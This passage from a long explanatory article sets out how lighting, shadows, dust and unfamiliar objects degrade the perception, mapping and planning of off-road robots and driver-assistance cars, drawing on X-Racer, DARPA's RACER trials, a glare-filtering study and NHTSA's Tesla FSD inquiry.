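# Why unusual lighting, objects and situations confuse robots navigating unmapped terrain

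## How a robot finds its way, and what changes without a map

Autonomous navigation means getting a vehicle or robot to a goal without a person steering it. The machine has to estimate where it is, work out which ground ahead it can cross, and pick a path. Robotaxis do this on streets that their operators have surveyed in advance. Off-road vehicles, legged robots and planetary rovers often do it on ground that nobody has mapped in useful detail. They have trouble there with things that barely slow a person down, such as a tree's shadow, low sun, a log under grass, or a few traffic cones in an odd place.

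The problem a shadow or a log causes depends on which part of the robot it affects. A navigation system runs several programs in sequence, each using the output of the one before, so an early error can look like ordinary data a few steps later.

### From sensor to steering

X-Racer, the off-road driving software of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), is a good worked example because *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes it part by part. It drives a Polaris RZR, a small off-road vehicle, at up to 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a set of goal positions, without satellite positioning or a precise map made beforehand. Suppose a ditch one metre wide crosses the vehicle's path in the shade of some trees.

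Navigation starts with the sensors, which turn light, echoes and motion into numbers. Four colour cameras supply images. Three lidars send out laser pulses and time their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation. Many vehicles also carry a satellite receiver and radar. The receiver gives the vehicle's position when it has a clear view of the sky. Radar works like lidar but uses radio waves, and it also measures the speed of the objects it hits.

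Shade does not affect lidar, which emits its own light. *A Survey on Sensor Technologies for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2020) lists lidar's weaknesses as sparse points at long distance, bad weather, and dark or mirror-like surfaces that send little of the laser back. Radar has a longer range. On the vehicle in *Radar-Only Off-Road Local Navigation* (2023), lidar points ended at about 50 metres while radar points continued beyond 250, and the radar detected a barrier at 80 metres that did not appear in the lidar data until the vehicle was within 40.

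In the camera image, the ditch is one dark band among many. The lidar can't see far into it from a distance because its beams arrive at a shallow angle. If the lidar is at height h above flat ground and the near edge of a ditch of width w is at distance d, the lowest beam that clears the edge drops h/d metres for every metre it travels forward, so it hits the far wall only w × h/d below ground level. For a lidar two metres up and a ditch one metre wide, that is 5 centimetres from 40 metres away and 20 centimetres from 10 metres away. The lidar would register only a slight dip even if the ditch were deep enough for the whole vehicle to fall in.

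Odometry then estimates the robot's motion step by step from the lidar scans and inertial measurements. Each step carries a small error, and these errors accumulate as drift. Localisation is the wider task of estimating the robot's position and heading, and keeping that estimate accurate over a long trip requires an outside reference, such as a satellite fix or a known landmark. X-Racer can tolerate some drift because its map moves with the vehicle, so the position estimate only has to be smooth and consistent over short stretches. A sudden error is worse because if the estimate jumps by half a metre between two scans, the edges of the ditch are recorded in the wrong map cells.

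In the mapping step, a neural network labels every pixel in the camera images as trail, ground, vegetation, rock, sky and so on. The software attaches those labels to the lidar points that fall on the same spot in the image, then sorts the points into a grid of 20-centimetre cubes. The grid surrounds the vehicle and is 100 metres long, 100 wide and 30 high. From it, the software builds an elevation map using the height of the lowest occupied cube in each column, corrected by hand-written rules that estimate where the ground lies beneath vegetation. Anything labelled as tree within 2.5 metres of the ground counts as an obstacle, but the software can ignore higher branches so that the vehicle may drive under a canopy.

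The ditch starts to disappear at this step. The 5 centimetres visible from 40 metres away amount to a quarter of a cube. No laser pulse reaches the floor of the ditch, so even if the neural network labels the dark band correctly, there are no lidar points to attach the label to. Frey and colleagues list this as a limitation of X-Racer, which does not account for risks that appear only in the image.

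The software then uses the elevation map and the labels to compute traversability, meaning how safely and easily the vehicle can cross each patch of ground. It stores the results in a costmap, a flat grid in which each cell has a value from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The value reflects slope, curvature, roughness, obstacles that stick up, and "negative obstacles" such as ditches and holes. Since each of these is uncertain, X-Racer treats the risk R as a probability distribution and summarises it by its conditional value at risk, CVaR = E[R | R ≥ q], where q is a chosen cut-off such as the 90th percentile. This is the average over the worst outcomes, so a cell that is probably fine but might break a wheel gets a higher value than it would if the software averaged over all outcomes.

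That caution only covers risks that appear in the elevation map, though. Before computing slopes, the software fills gaps in the map by interpolating between the nearest measured heights. The two banks of a ditch are usually at about the same height, so interpolating between them makes the ditch look like flat ground. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024), a follow-up study, calls this gap-filling naive and the stack unreliable where lidar points are sparse. X-Racer keeps a separate record of how many points support each cell, which shows where data are missing, but this helps only if a later step uses it.

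The last step is the planner, which uses the costmap, the elevation map, the goal and a model of how the vehicle moves to produce a trajectory for the steering and throttle to follow. X-Racer's planner simulates many possible trajectories up to five seconds ahead, 30 times a second. It looks for the fastest smooth route at acceptable risk, within strict limits on rollover, collision and speed. If the maps show a ditch as flat, low-risk ground, the fastest route goes straight into it.

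Delay makes this worse because X-Racer needs more than 500 milliseconds to turn sensor data into traversability estimates, and at 15 metres per second the vehicle travels 7.5 metres in that time. In the example above, the visible drop fills one whole cube when the ditch is 10 metres away, which leaves 2.5 metres for braking. This rough calculation assumes one beam, flat ground and top speed, but it shows why Frey and colleagues treat the delay as a limit on the vehicle's safe speed.

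Field robots have mistaken unseen ground both for safe ground and for hazards. In *Large-Scale Tunnel Air-Ground Collaboration With FLISP* (2026), a ground vehicle's lidar had a blind spot directly ahead. The planner treated the blind spot as safe to cross and routed the path straight through it, which in a curved tunnel meant steering at the outer wall. Methods that accumulated a map over time avoided this error because earlier scans had already covered the patch, though their maps eventually collapsed in deep curves. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) reports the opposite error, in which a costmap built only from the latest depth readings can show false ditches in the sensors' blind spots. As a remedy, *STEP* (2023) checks that the robot has had an unblocked view of a cell from enough different points before judging whether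 the cell contains a hole. That suits a robot that has time to move about and look, but a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second mostly gets one approach from one side.

### What a prior map supplies

A prior map is made before the trip, from earlier drives, surveys or overhead images. If it were detailed enough, it would already show the ditch, and neither the shade nor the laser's shallow angle would matter much.

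The map also holds landmarks at known positions, and matching them against the sensor data cancels the drift that odometry builds up. It can hold permitted routes, so the planner starts from a short list of lanes and tracks instead of all the ground in sight. It also provides a check on perception. If the map shows level ground where the lidar measures a pit, one of them is wrong, and software can respond to the mismatch before working out which.

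A map made in advance can greatly reduce what a robot has to work out as it drives. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested how well a vehicle's steering avoided rollover and collisions as speed rose, using rugged, hilly trails in Michigan and speeds of 4 to 10 metres per second. The researchers gave the planners a scanned terrain map beforehand, so the planners had the shape of each hill before the vehicle reached it. This is a fair way to test steering, but it provides little evidence of how a vehicle would handle the same hills without a map.

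Good maps of off-road terrain are scarce. Frey and colleagues point out that a robot may be the first to visit a place, as in space exploration, or that the place may have changed with the seasons since it was surveyed. Stuart Young, who manages an off-road programme described below, told the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, that even the highest-resolution maps his teams could get lacked the detail they needed (*DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*). He added that wreckage or parked vehicles may block a route that was open when the map was made, and that little information is available about terrain under dense jungle canopy.

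A robot without a prior map can build one as it moves while estimating its position in it, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The map helps when the robot returns to a place, but on the first pass it contains only what the robot's own sensors have just measured, so it can't be used to correct those measurements. If the software mistakes a shadow for a hole, or a hole for a shadow, the error is recorded in the map as terrain.

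Engineers increasingly use a learned model to fill in the ground that the sensors miss. Frey and colleagues trained a neural network, RoadRunner, to take early, sparse data and predict the map that X-Racer would build after the vehicle had driven closer and measured the ground properly. RoadRunner cut the delay from 500 to 140 milliseconds and the error in estimated height by 36 per cent, and it could identify hazards from the image alone. Unlike X-Racer, though, it has no theoretical guarantees, and tree shadows substantially impeded obstacle detection by camera in the test drives. Without a map, the robot also has to rely on the network's predictions about the ground, which are based on the places where the training drives took place.

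### Three ways for input to be unfamiliar

Engineers call input "out-of-distribution", or OOD, when it differs from a learned model's training data in a way that can make the model's output unreliable. The term comes from statistics, where training examples are treated as pairs of an input x, such as an image, and a correct answer y, such as "rock", drawn from a joint distribution P(x, y). If the robot later meets pairs from a different distribution, the accuracy measured in training is no longer a reliable guide to the model's performance. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has not agreed on a more precise definition. They add that a model can also fail on rare inputs from the original distribution because it saw too few of them in training.

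Changed appearance sounds like the mildest case. The objects and the right answers stay the same, but the images look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that P(x) changes while P(y | x), the correct answer for a given input, does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The shaded ditch can belong here too, if the training images showed ditches mostly in sunlight.

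A new kind of object poses a different problem, because the model has no category for it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls this semantic shift, a change in the categories. Young's example in the AFCEA interview was barbed wire. The test area had barbed-wire fences that a robot should not drive into, but the software had no class for them.

Familiar things can also confuse a robot when they appear in a new combination. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot may have learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchens around them, and so fail to recognise a pan left on a sofa. On a road or track, a robot may even label every object correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the combination changes what the objects mean. This is called a semantic anomaly, a scene with recognisable parts in an unusual combination that calls for different behaviour.

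A model can still assign high confidence to its answer under these conditions. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each class it was built with and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The probabilities always add up to one, and there is no "none of these" option. If a patch of wire fence scores 6 for vegetation, 2 for rock and 1 for trail, softmax gives vegetation 98 per cent. If all three scores were ten lower, meaning the patch matched every class poorly, vegetation would still get 98 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Sinha and colleagues report that softmax outputs are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is why engineers have built separate methods for scoring how unfamiliar an input is.

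### What a driver knows about a country road

People handle much of this with what gets called common sense. *RACER's finish line* (2026), from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, illustrates this vague term with the example of someone driving down a country road. At the crest of a hill, the driver cannot see the far side but does not brake, because roads seldom just end. Further on, a car is parked awkwardly on the shoulder, with a cluster of orange cones ahead. The driver slows down and pays closer attention, because there may be workers or an accident.

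Common sense here means filling in unseen ground from experience and noticing, early enough to slow down, when a scene no longer fits that experience. The chain described above is weak at both. X-Racer interpolates across what it has not measured, and Frey and colleagues contrast it with a rally driver who anticipates where the road goes after a tight corner. A costmap can mark the car and each cone as obstacles with free ground in between, but it does not represent the workers who might step out from behind them.

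The two abilities also conflict. A driver who assumes the road continues beyond a crest will occasionally find it washed out, and a model trained mostly on level ground may predict level ground where there is a ditch. How much the robot should rely on a prediction depends on signs that it is about to fail, but the robot has to detect those signs with the same sensors and models that the unusual scene has disrupted.

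### What the RACER programme tested

DARPA says its software from RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) now does something like what the driver does. The programme began in 2021 to make driverless military vehicles cross rough country as fast as a human driver would. DARPA supplied identical vehicles to three teams, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and JPL, which developed the software. The vehicles are Polaris RZRs with lidar, radar, stereo, colour and infrared cameras and inertial sensors, which together collect four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022).

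The first experiment took place at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, in March and April 2022. The teams made more than 40 runs of about two miles and reached just under 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). According to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), the teams' biggest difficulty was identifying, classifying and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds. A second experiment that September added larger and steeper hills.

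By March 2023 the vehicles no longer carried anyone, although a safety operator followed in a chase car. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 runs, a top speed of about 25 miles per hour, and 246 miles in 24.6 hours on course, which averages 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Young had put the average speed of an Abrams tank, the programme's initial benchmark, at about 28 km/h.

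The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was the most direct test of driving on unfamiliar ground. The two remaining teams, from JPL and the University of Washington, had never driven there, had received no sensor data from the area and got no practice on arrival. They could improve their software only on site, in the time the experiment allowed. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports over 30 runs and more than 150 miles without anyone on board, through brush, hidden ditches and creek crossings, at up to 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), with equivalent results at night. These runs are good evidence that vehicles can cover long distances in terrain new to them. DARPA named lower intervention rates as a goal for this phase, but its reports on these experiments do not give the number of times a person had to step in or the rate.

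Later trials are less well documented. In October 2025 Army engineers used a heavy tracked RACER vehicle in a mine-clearing exercise at Fort Hood, and in November soldiers at Fort Irwin sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle. DARPA writes that the vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" and that the software works independently of GPS and pre-mapped routes, but it gives no speeds, intervention rates or error rates for these trials. The U.S. Air Force's caption for the Fort Hood exercise, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (2025), calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous". Young himself speaks of "decreasing reliance on GPS", and *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, in the trade magazine Inside GNSS, interprets the programme as treating satellite positioning as one input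 among many.

Young's best-known claim is that retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. This may well be true, but DARPA does not specify how much new data the retraining requires or how accurate the model is before and after. Even if it is, the vehicle must already have gathered data in the new environment and have a day available for retraining, so the claim does not cover a vehicle encountering a barbed-wire fence for the first time.

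The latest trial took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on an Army article, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* both report that four driverless vehicles searched for mock targets as a team and that a human had to approve any attack. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider story, says the robots found a closed box with a drone inside, but OKDIARIO says the lead vehicle was carrying it. OKDIARIO's account is closer to the Army article and is probably right.

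Digi24 also reports that the vehicles built their own terrain maps as they went, without satellite coordinates. The mission did begin with satellite images, however. According to OKDIARIO, an operator sets the route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles then sense the ground for themselves. A person with an overhead view therefore chooses the general route, and the software handles the rocks and ditches along it. OKDIARIO adds that no figures on hits, failures or response times are public. DARPA planned a further trial for December to collect soldiers' opinions.

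## How glare, shadow and dust corrupt what the sensors report

The ditch in the earlier example lay in the shade of some trees, and the cameras recorded it as one dark band among many. This happened partly because a scene with both bright sun and deep shade can exceed the range of brightness that a camera measures well in one shot.

### How a camera turns light into numbers

A camera has a grid of light-sensitive cells behind its lens, one per pixel. During the exposure, light knocks electrons loose and each cell collects them. The camera then converts each cell's electron count into a brightness value, often from 0 to 255.

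Each pixel in a camera sensor can hold only so many electrons. Once it is full, or saturated, it records no more light. Neighbouring saturated pixels all have the same maximum value, so any edge between them disappears from the image, and later processing of that image cannot recover it.

In the dark, the problem is noise. Light arrives at random, so if a cell collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The electronics add their own noise, r. The signal-to-noise ratio is N / √(N + r²), which falls as the light fades. Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest signal a cell can hold and the faintest one that stands out from the electronic noise.

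A cell that holds 10,000 electrons, with an electronic noise of 3, has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1. If sunlit soil just fills the cell, soil in deep shade might be 200 times darker and yield 50 electrons, while a log lying on it, reflecting two-thirds as much light, yields 33. In the sun, the log and soil would differ by about 3,300 electrons against a noise of 130, and the log would be easy to see. In the shade, they differ by 17 against a noise of 10, so the log's edge is hard to tell from random speckle. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the speckle but also blurs fine detail.

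An exposure eight times as long would make the log visible, with a difference of 133 electrons against noise of 26, but it would also turn all the sunlit soil white. At 15 metres per second, a 20-millisecond exposure also blurs nearby ground, because the vehicle moves 30 centimetres while the shutter is open. Some cameras combine a short and a long exposure to capture a wider range of brightness, but a moving vehicle takes the two from slightly different positions. Automatic exposure uses recent frames to set the next one, so a vehicle leaving a forest may record several nearly white images before the exposure adjusts.

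At night, a camera may not get enough light at any practical exposure. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said the company's cameras have particular difficulty with small animals on dark roads, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS.

### Edges that vanish and edges that aren't there

Low sun saturates the pixels around it and also spreads a pale veil over the rest of the picture, because some of its light scatters off the lens and any dirt on it. If the veil adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel, the log and the soil in the shade still differ by 17 electrons, but the noise rises from 10 to about 46 and the log disappears. Subtracting the veil's average brightness doesn't help because its random variation remains.

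Shadows add edges. The outline of a tree's shadow on pale soil can be sharper than the rim of a real ditch. It also moves with the sun and the wind, which matters for software that tracks small distinctive patches, called features, from one frame to the next. Xu, Zauner and Tarapore (2025), in *Blind-Wayfarer*, note that high-contrast shadows and rapid changes of light under a forest canopy make features less distinctive and harder to find again, so the matching becomes unreliable. (Between day and night the whole appearance of a place changes, which causes trouble for place recognition.)

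Reflections make objects appear in the wrong place. A puddle reflects the trees behind it, and a pair of cameras measuring the distance to the reflected trees will place them below the ground. Software that looks for drops can therefore detect a deep hole where there is only a shallow puddle.

Airborne dust hides edges and creates new ones. A standard model gives the brightness that reaches the camera as J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)), where J is the object's true brightness, A the brightness of the lit dust, d the distance and β the density of the plume. With β at 0.1 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 37 per cent of its contrast and one 30 metres away keeps 5 per cent. The plume also has its own outline, and when the sun lights it from the side it may look like a solid bank of earth. Much of this dust comes from the robot itself or from a vehicle it is following.

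### How a bad match becomes a false distance

A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same spot in two images taken side by side. The spot's shift between the images, called the disparity δ, gives the distance z = f·b/δ, where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the lenses. With a focal length of 420 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, a patch of floor 4 metres away shifts by 5.25 pixels. If the match is off by half a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 40 centimetres. At 10 metres, the same mismatch makes it wrong by two to three metres.

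The depth estimate depends on the software finding roughly the right match. A saturated or very dark patch gives it nothing to match, which leaves a hole in the depth image. Where a pattern repeats or a reflection lies across the surface, the software may pair two unrelated spots, and the distance can be off by any amount.

An active stereo camera projects an infrared pattern onto the scene to make up for missing texture. This works well on a blank wall but badly on shiny surfaces. Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, describes three ways it fails indoors. A polished floor deflects the pattern, leaving holes in the depth data, or bounces it along several paths, causing large depth errors called spikes. Glass lets the infrared light pass through. Sunlight from a window also contains infrared, which can saturate the sensor.

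### From a patch of glare to a phantom obstacle

Suppose a small robot drives down a corridor where a ceiling lamp shines on the polished floor 4 metres ahead. The camera is 40 centimetres above the floor and has the stereo geometry just described. The costmap has the same settings as the one on Tsai's robot.

Within the patch of glare, the stereo software makes a wrong match and computes a disparity of 14 pixels instead of 5.25, which gives a distance of 1.5 metres instead of 4. The line of sight to that pixel descends 10 centimetres for every metre and meets the floor at 4 metres. At 1.5 metres, it is still 25 centimetres above the floor, so the software places a point in mid-air. The costmap treats anything between 10 centimetres and 2 metres above the floor as an obstacle, including this point.

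One bad reading isn't enough to block a cell. Each cell has an occupancy value p that starts at 0.5 and changes with every frame. With full weight on each reading, Tsai's rule is p_new = 0.85·p_old + 0.15·obs, where obs is 1 for an obstacle and 0 for free space. The robot marks the cell as an obstacle when p passes 0.7. Consecutive false obstacle readings raise p to 0.575, 0.639, 0.693 and then 0.739, so a false obstacle appears after four frames, or about 0.13 seconds at the camera's 30 frames per second.

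Removing a false obstacle from the map can take much longer than adding one. The cell's occupancy value has to fall below 0.5, which requires new readings that show the cell is empty. If glare leaves only holes in that part of the depth image, no such readings arrive and the cell keeps its old value.

The costmap also adds a 55-centimetre margin around every obstacle to keep the robot at a distance. In a corridor two metres wide, the margin around a single phantom cell in the middle overlaps the margins along both walls. Every path past the phantom then carries a penalty, so the planner accepts the penalty, looks for another route or stops. By this stage the phantom has the same format as a real box on the floor, and the planner cannot distinguish them.

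### Filtering glare before it reaches the map

Tsai's remedy is to estimate how reliable each depth reading is before adding it to the map. A small neural network takes the colour image, the depth image and the change in depth since the last frame, and gives every pixel a reliability R between 0 and 1. Readings with R below 0.3 have no effect on the map, and the rest count in proportion to R.

To identify wrong readings for training the network, Tsai projected earlier depth images into the current view as the robot moved. Real objects stay in place across these projections, while reflections drift with the viewpoint. Comparing successive frames from one viewpoint is risky because glare that lasts several frames looks like a stable surface. The training target for each pixel was R = exp(−|D − D*|/σ), where D is the measured depth, D* is the depth on which several views agreed, and σ is the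 error expected at that range.

The experiments used a real robot with an Intel RealSense D435, a common active stereo camera, in three indoor settings: a corridor with a polished floor, a lobby with glass walls and an automatic door, and a room with glossy tiles and sun from a window. Tsai graded the glare as none, mild or severe. The only simulated element was a stress test, which injected artificial depth errors into the recordings. A filter that compared frames over time let through 45 per cent of the errors that lasted three frames, while the multi-view check let through less than 1.2 per cent of even those that lasted five.

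Without glare, every method reached the goal every time. Under severe glare, 45 per cent of the raw depth readings were holes and 28 per cent were spikes, and the methods' success rates differed widely.

| Method under severe glare | False-obstacle rate | Successful runs | Emergency stops per 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary depth fusion (baseline) | 0.432 | 28.6% | 6.84 |
| Discarding invalid or out-of-range depths | 0.350 | 45.5% | 5.10 |
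| Median of neighbouring pixels | 0.310 | 52.0% | 4.50 |
| Rejecting sudden changes over time | 0.245 | 68.5% | 3.20 |
| Tsai's reliability filter | 0.056 | 91.4% | 0.85 |

With at least 20 runs per setting, the gap between 28.6 and 91.4 per cent is far too large to be chance. The case for a learned filter is weaker under mild glare, where simply rejecting sudden changes over time already gave 95.0 per cent success, against 98.2 for Tsai's method. The filter adds only 6.5 milliseconds per frame on the robot's small computer.

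The test recordings came from the same three environments as the training data, but from different drives. Tsai concludes that the network learned the pattern of the camera's failures rather than particular backgrounds. Success rates of 85.5 to 94.5 per cent across three quite different kinds of glare support this, but a test in a new building would be more convincing, and one on wet rock under an open sky would be harder.

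The filter can also hide real obstacles. Tsai acknowledges this for large mirrors, wet floors and glass façades, where most of the view is unreliable. The update rule suggests how this could happen. If a real obstacle has a reliability of 0.4 in every frame, the rule as written pulls the cell's value towards 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold for marking the cell as free. A cell starting at 0.9 would cross that threshold in about ten frames, or a third of a second. Tsai proposes that the robot slow down and look again from other angles when too many pixels are unreliable, but the experiments did not include this safeguard.

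### What lidar and radar add

Shadows and darkness hardly affect lidar, and low sun mostly just shortens its range. Dust causes more trouble because the grains reflect part of each pulse, creating a cloud of points in front of the vehicle that can resemble a wall. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, and software can keep the last one, which more often comes from the ground. In thick dust, though, the ground may return no detectable echo, because the light has to cross the plume twice. In the plume described above, only about 0.25 per cent of the light would survive the trip to an object 30 metres away and back. Lidar also has trouble close up, and Xu and colleagues point out that in confined spaces an obstacle may be nearer than the sensor's minimum range.

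Radar works much better in dust. Vehicle radars typically use waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fine dust almost undisturbed, but this long wavelength also limits how much detail they can detect. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 10-centimetre antenna produces a beam about two metres wide at a distance of 50 metres. A beam that wide can detect a truck in a dust cloud but can't show which side of a track a log lies on. Dry wood and soil also reflect radar weakly compared with metal, and waves that bounce off walls or the ground can make the radar report objects that aren't there. A radar that doesn't measure height may report an overhead bridge as an obstacle on the road.

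### Tesla's cameras and the missing warnings

Bad sensor data are less dangerous if the software detects that they are bad. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is now considering a case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software apparently failed to do so. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras alone while a driver supervises.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an inquiry into four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. By 18 March 2026 the count had reached nine, and NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for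 a recall.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when conditions impair the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

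Tesla started work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

In a second summary of the same date and title, NHTSA notes that Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means using the raw counts from the camera's cells instead of a processed picture, it could preserve faint differences that the processing discards. It could not restore a saturated pixel or remove the random noise of scattered light, and it would not help with dust between the camera and the road.

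The regulator's questions show how little public information there is about the detector's performance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver, and how many correct and false detections it makes. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks about Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

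Such an alarm is hard to set. If it goes off whenever the sun is low, drivers will learn to ignore it, and if the car brakes each time, the braking creates another hazard. NHTSA has also investigated unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed that inquiry, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

Tesla's answers in the visibility case were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24, including those on photon counting and the details of each crash. The public may not see much of these answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists. Digital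 Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) described the investigation as still under way, and NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor a closure since.

The nine crashes are good evidence that the warning can fail, but weak evidence of how often it does. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. It has also asked for the miles driven in each mode, which are needed to calculate a crash rate and compare FSD in glare with human drivers or with cars that have radar.

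FSD is also a supervised system on roads. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Tesla says the system requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, and a driver who notices the glare can take over. An off-road robot out of contact with its operator has no such backup. The Tesla case is still relevant to it because a robot that also fails to detect that its cameras no longer provide a usable view will keep driving at a speed suited to clear conditions.

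### Whether cameras are enough

Musk argues for using cameras alone because a second sensor can make the combined result worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". In the same exchange, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

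NHTSA has added to the dispute by naming an internal Tesla document, titled "Radar Saves Us", in its letter. The agency writes that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That may be right, but the document is not public and the inference rests largely on its title.

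The statistics of combining sensors partly support both sides. If two sensors make independent errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best weighted average of their measurements has a variance of 1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), which is smaller than either. More sensors should therefore help, but only if the software has the right variances. A coarse radar that reports a bridge as a stopped truck makes errors far larger than its normal variance suggests, and a car that gives those reports full weight will brake unnecessarily. Musk's claim is plausible for that kind of radar but much less convincing for one that measures height and separates nearby objects. In glare or dust, the camera's errors are the ones that suddenly grow.

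A robot with radar would therefore still need to detect when its camera is failing. If the software keeps giving a washed-out image its usual weight, it can reject a correct radar return because the image shows no obstacle. The RACER vehicles carry cameras, lidar and radar, and in a thick dust plume their software would have to discount most of the camera and lidar data. The radar might then be enough to avoid a truck but not to find a gap between logs, so the safe speed would fall even though the radar still worked.

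## How learned terrain models misjudge unfamiliar ground

Even with clean sensor data, a robot has to judge what it can drive over. Tall grass and a boulder can both appear in a lidar scan as a bump half a metre high, but the robot can drive through only the grass. Software estimates traversability from the ground's shape, its appearance, or what happened when a robot drove over something similar. These methods all work well on ground like that where engineers developed them, but can go badly wrong elsewhere.

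### Judging ground by shape and appearance

*DGT-Map* (2026) summarises the classical methods, which calculate slope, step height, roughness and curvature from lidar or depth data. Step height is the difference in height between neighbouring map cells, and roughness is how far the measured points scatter around a smooth surface. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) divides slope and step height by the largest values the robot can handle and multiplies the results to get a cost between 0 and 1.

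Suppose the map cells are 20 centimetres wide and the robot can handle a slope of 30 degrees (a gradient of 0.58) and a step of 15 centimetres. A tree root 5 centimetres high has a gradient of 5/20 = 0.25, so its cost is (0.25/0.58) × (5/15), or about 0.14. A boulder 50 centimetres high exceeds both limits and gets the maximum cost of 1. A clump of grass 50 centimetres high gets the same cost if it is dense enough to stop the laser, because the calculation doesn't account for grass bending.

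*SAM-VTP* (2026) measures slope over a wide patch of the image to match the scale at which a robot crosses the ground. Vegetation a robot could drive through can look steep at individual pixels, so the method also limits how far the measured shape can override a judgement based on surface type.

That judgement comes from the camera images, in which a neural network labels each pixel with a class of surface, as in X-Racer. An engineer then gives each class a penalty. This separates grass from boulders, but people have to label the training images, and the list of classes is fixed. Ground labelled "grass" or "dirt" is also not reliably safe to cross, because safety depends on the local shape of the ground and on the robot, as Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*. For example, a four-legged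 robot can climb stairs that would stop a wheeled one.

### How a robot labels its own training data

A robot can also label its own training images by driving, an approach called self-supervised learning. The camera records a patch of ground ahead, and a few seconds later the wheels cross it. Software uses the robot's estimated motion to match sensor readings from the crossing to the earlier image. Each match gives one training example.

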